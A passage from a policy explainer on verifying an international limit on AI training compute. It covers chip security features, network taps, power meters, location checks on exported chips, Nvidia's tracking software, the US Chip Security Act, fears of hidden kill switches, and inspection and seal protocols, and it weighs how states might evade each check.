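Baker and colleagues drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. In principle, each could verify compliance by itself.

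| Layer | Evidence | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of what each chip ran | Extract the keys or exploit a flaw |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Send traffic by a route without a tap |
| Sensors such as power meters | How hard the chips worked | Declare wasteful work as cover |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Use few people and choose loyal ones |
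| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Coach the staff |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and hacking | Keep the project off ordinary networks |

When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange intermediate results, so a tap on the cables between them can monitor much of the work. The tap would compare the traffic with the job the state declared. Both states would have to vet the tap, and it would analyse the data confidentially so that inspectors learned little beyond whether the declaration was true.

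A power meter can't identify a job, but it can help show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing a site did. Suppose the site with 10,000 chips declares that it spent June training a small customer-service model. The state gives its program and data to a separate cluster that both sides guard. The cluster reruns randomly chosen pieces of the training and gets matching results. The power meter shows that the chips worked at full load for all 30 days, but the rerun indicates that the job should have taken only 20. The state may have written a slow program, or it may have used the other ten days for something else.

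This site can perform 8.6 × 10^24 calculations in ten days, so a state that repeated the deception every month for a year would just exceed the limit. Inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast an efficient version of each program runs. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates among the open research problems, along with detecting code and data that a state has designed to fool a partial rerun.

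*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes putting the inspector's device next to the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the device's two main parts, a "guarantee processor" that checks what the AI chip does and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. It considers building these parts into new chips and adding them to existing ones. Baker and colleagues group the idea with the network taps, and warn that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

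Such a device could also stop a chip that was being used to break the rules. That would make the agreement easier to enforce, but it would let whoever controlled the device shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Several layers of verification are better than one. If three layers each missed a violation half the time, independently of one another, all three would miss it one time in eight. The real figure would be higher, because a state that controls the building, the cables and the staff can attack several layers at once.

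The layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, because whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues expected states to find ways around the chip and device layers until research made substantial progress, and said that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They called for funding, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the designs. Location checks have moved faster than the rest because the United States wants them for its export controls.

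### Location checks on exported chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from the smuggling that investigators have found. But if a state gathered only a tenth of those chips in one place, and each performed 10^15 useful calculations a second, they could reach the imaginary agreement's limit in 26 days.

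Chips are easy to divert because they often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five ways of finding out where chips end up: in-person inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria.

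Ping-based checks measure how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server, much as the hospital timed replies from its own server. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still recommend inspections for following up suspicious results, and they concede that ping-based checks have serious limitations.

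One limitation is precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which are more than 1,000 km apart. It is not enough for an agreement that counts chips building by building, because two data centres on opposite sides of a city would be indistinguishable.

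A smuggler can also refuse to take part. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that whoever has the machine can cut its power or decline to run the test for their GPU certificate. A failure to respond therefore has to count as evidence, which requires a record of who bought each chip and an official who follows up when a chip stops responding. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, has extremely limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

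### Nvidia's own software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and combines reports from the servers with communication delays. Nvidia has also created a compliance chief post that will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the software requirement.

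At 100,000 GPUs, this is far larger than any academic test of location checks, but it is less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled in two years. The rule also applies to companies that run a visible rental business, but a shell company that buys servers through a reseller and ships them to Shenzhen won't install the software. At best, Nvidia would notice that some of the chips it had sold never reported.

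Knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using it or for what purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access to GPU servers, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. Location checks under an international AI agreement would have the same weakness, because a state could do prohibited work on chips rented abroad while its own data centres complied.

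Nvidia's announcement weakens the claim that location checks are impractical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the rules, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

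Independent researchers at the think tank IAPS had reached a similar view, concluding in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only check based on delays seemed feasible and relatively cheap. A later IAPS report co-written by Avellar, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sets out options for export checks that could be in place in about a year. These estimates are for checks meant to catch smugglers, and a check that could withstand a state's engineers would take much longer.

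### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make location checks on exported chips a requirement of US law. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China. By July, the bill's supporters expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

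Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, and he agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The defence bill would also include the MATCH Act, on chip-making equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The final text was not yet out on 4 December, so the details could change.

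The version of the bill that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require "chip security mechanisms" on covered chips sent abroad. These mechanisms include software, hardware, and audits and inventories at the buyer's premises, and the department chooses among them. If it required only statements from exporters, the result would be much closer to the self-declarations in the European Commission's cloud tender than to a measurement.

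Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is good. A smuggler who can predict the audits needs the right chips in the racks only when the auditors come. The Commerce Department could fix this in its own rules without waiting for Congress.

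The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. A function that only signs a random number adds far less risk than one that collects data about the customer's work and sends it abroad.

### China's suspicion of the H20

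China had raised a similar objection earlier. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking functions on exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied the claims and said its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

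The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page defending the act, quotes that slogan with approval and says that the act forbids such features. But the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The government couldn't use the act to demand an off switch, but the clause as quoted doesn't stop a company from adding one, and a later Congress could remove the clause. A Chinese buyer also has no reason to take an American law as evidence of what the chip contains. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

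Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the company can't easily prove it. Testing the chip from outside won't find a well-made switch. If the switch responds only to one particular 128-bit message, nobody will find that message by trying messages at random. The Chinese authorities would have to scan the circuits of sample chips and compare them with the design. As with the hospital's misrouted prompts, checking 59 randomly chosen chips would give a 95% chance of finding a switch hidden in 5% of a delivery. If each chip cost $30,000 and scanning destroyed it, the chips alone would cost about $1.8 million, which a state can afford.

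Getting the design is harder, because it is among Nvidia's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues list the comparison of scanned circuits with their design files as an open research problem. They also propose open-source designs for the security parts of a chip. Both sides could then read the part that signs messages and stores keys while the rest of the chip stayed secret, though the rest could still contain a hidden switch.

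A location check can at least avoid adding to these fears. The host state can put its own small computer between the chip and the inspector's server, which works like this:

1. The server sends a random number.
2. The host's computer combines it with a random number of its own, hashes the two together and passes only the hash to the chip. The inspector can't choose what reaches the chip, so the challenge can't contain a secret command.
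3. The chip signs the hash. The two sides use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, which leaves no room to hide stolen data in it.
4. The host's computer checks the signature and returns it with its own random number. The server recalculates the hash, checks the signature and notes the time.

The extra steps should take well under a millisecond if the chip signs quickly. Any delay makes the location less precise, so both sides would want a fast signing circuit. This arrangement protects the host only from the location check, not from a switch that someone can reach by another route, such as a driver update.

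### Inspections, seals and jointly built devices

The inspecting state has its own suspicions. A fast, correctly signed reply might come from a relay with a stolen key, and the list of chips might leave out a second data centre. Inspectors in the building can deal with the relay. A visit could go like this:

1. Each state has already declared its sites, with the serial number and public key of every chip.
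2. The inspectors name a site and arrive within a day.
3. They pick 149 chips from the list at random, find each one and connect to it directly. Each chip signs a number that the inspectors have just generated. If 2% of the declared chips were missing, a sample of this size would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
4. Both sides put seals on the servers and photograph them closely.
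5. At the next visit, they compare the seals with the photographs.

The state must not know in advance which sites inspectors will sample, or it could put chips only at those sites. If it has learned to copy keys, it could also move one set of chips from site to site and pass it off as several sets. Inspecting a few sites on the same day would prevent that.

A tamper-evident seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a case, though it doesn't keep anyone out. A state could learn to forge a seal it had made itself, so the inspectors need their own, with a pattern that is hard to reproduce. Glitter set in clear resin is a cheap example.

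Servers also break down. If a site has 1,250 servers and 1% need opening each month, technicians will break 12 or 13 seals a month for repairs. Either an inspector has to live near the site or the state has to keep each opened server out of use until the next visit. An enclosure that erases the chip's keys when someone breaks in would reveal a break-in even between visits, but Baker and colleagues say the design of suitable enclosures is still unfinished.

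The host will also distrust the inspectors' taps and sensors, suspecting, for example, that a power meter contains a microphone or a radio. One remedy is for the inspectors to bring 20 supposedly identical devices, let the host pick ten to take apart, and install the other ten. If four of the 20 contained a radio, the host would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 50%. Building the devices together from an agreed design would help more, because engineers from both sides would see each component go in.

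The cluster for rerunning declared work needs similar treatment. Neither state would put its secret models on a machine that its rival had built and guarded alone. The two states could buy ordinary chips from randomly selected shops, assemble the cluster under joint guard, and allow it to output only the result of each comparison. According to Baker and colleagues, states still have to build clusters that both sides can physically secure.

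American companies would have to accept these checks too. If the United States wants to send inspectors to Chinese data centres on a day's notice, it has to let Chinese inspectors into data centres in Virginia. Export controls avoid that problem because the United States imposes them on its customers and nobody inspects American sites in return.

### Where the scheme could break

Critics can object to the rule as well as the checks. A limit on calculations gets weaker as training methods improve, because a model that needs 10^26 calculations today may need half as many with better software. Baker and colleagues accept that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer, and they leave that question to a separate analysis. They also warn that verification can do harm by exposing secrets, slowing innovation and concentrating power in whoever runs it.

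The most serious gap is the hidden data centre, because seals, taps and timed replies work only on chips that the inspectors know about. A large site is hard to conceal. At about a kilowatt each, 45,000 chips need 45 megawatts before cooling, and satellite images might show the building or its power lines. But the state could split the chips among 50 sites of 900, each below the agreement's threshold of 1,000. Slow connections between the sites would delay a training run, though they might not prevent it.

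The agreement could lower the threshold to 100 chips, but then inspectors would have to visit universities and ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so that the checks don't intrude on smaller work. Alternatively, inspectors could count chips at the factories that make them and compare the total with the declarations. A state with its own chip factory would then have to admit inspectors there, and the count would miss every chip that left a factory before counting began.
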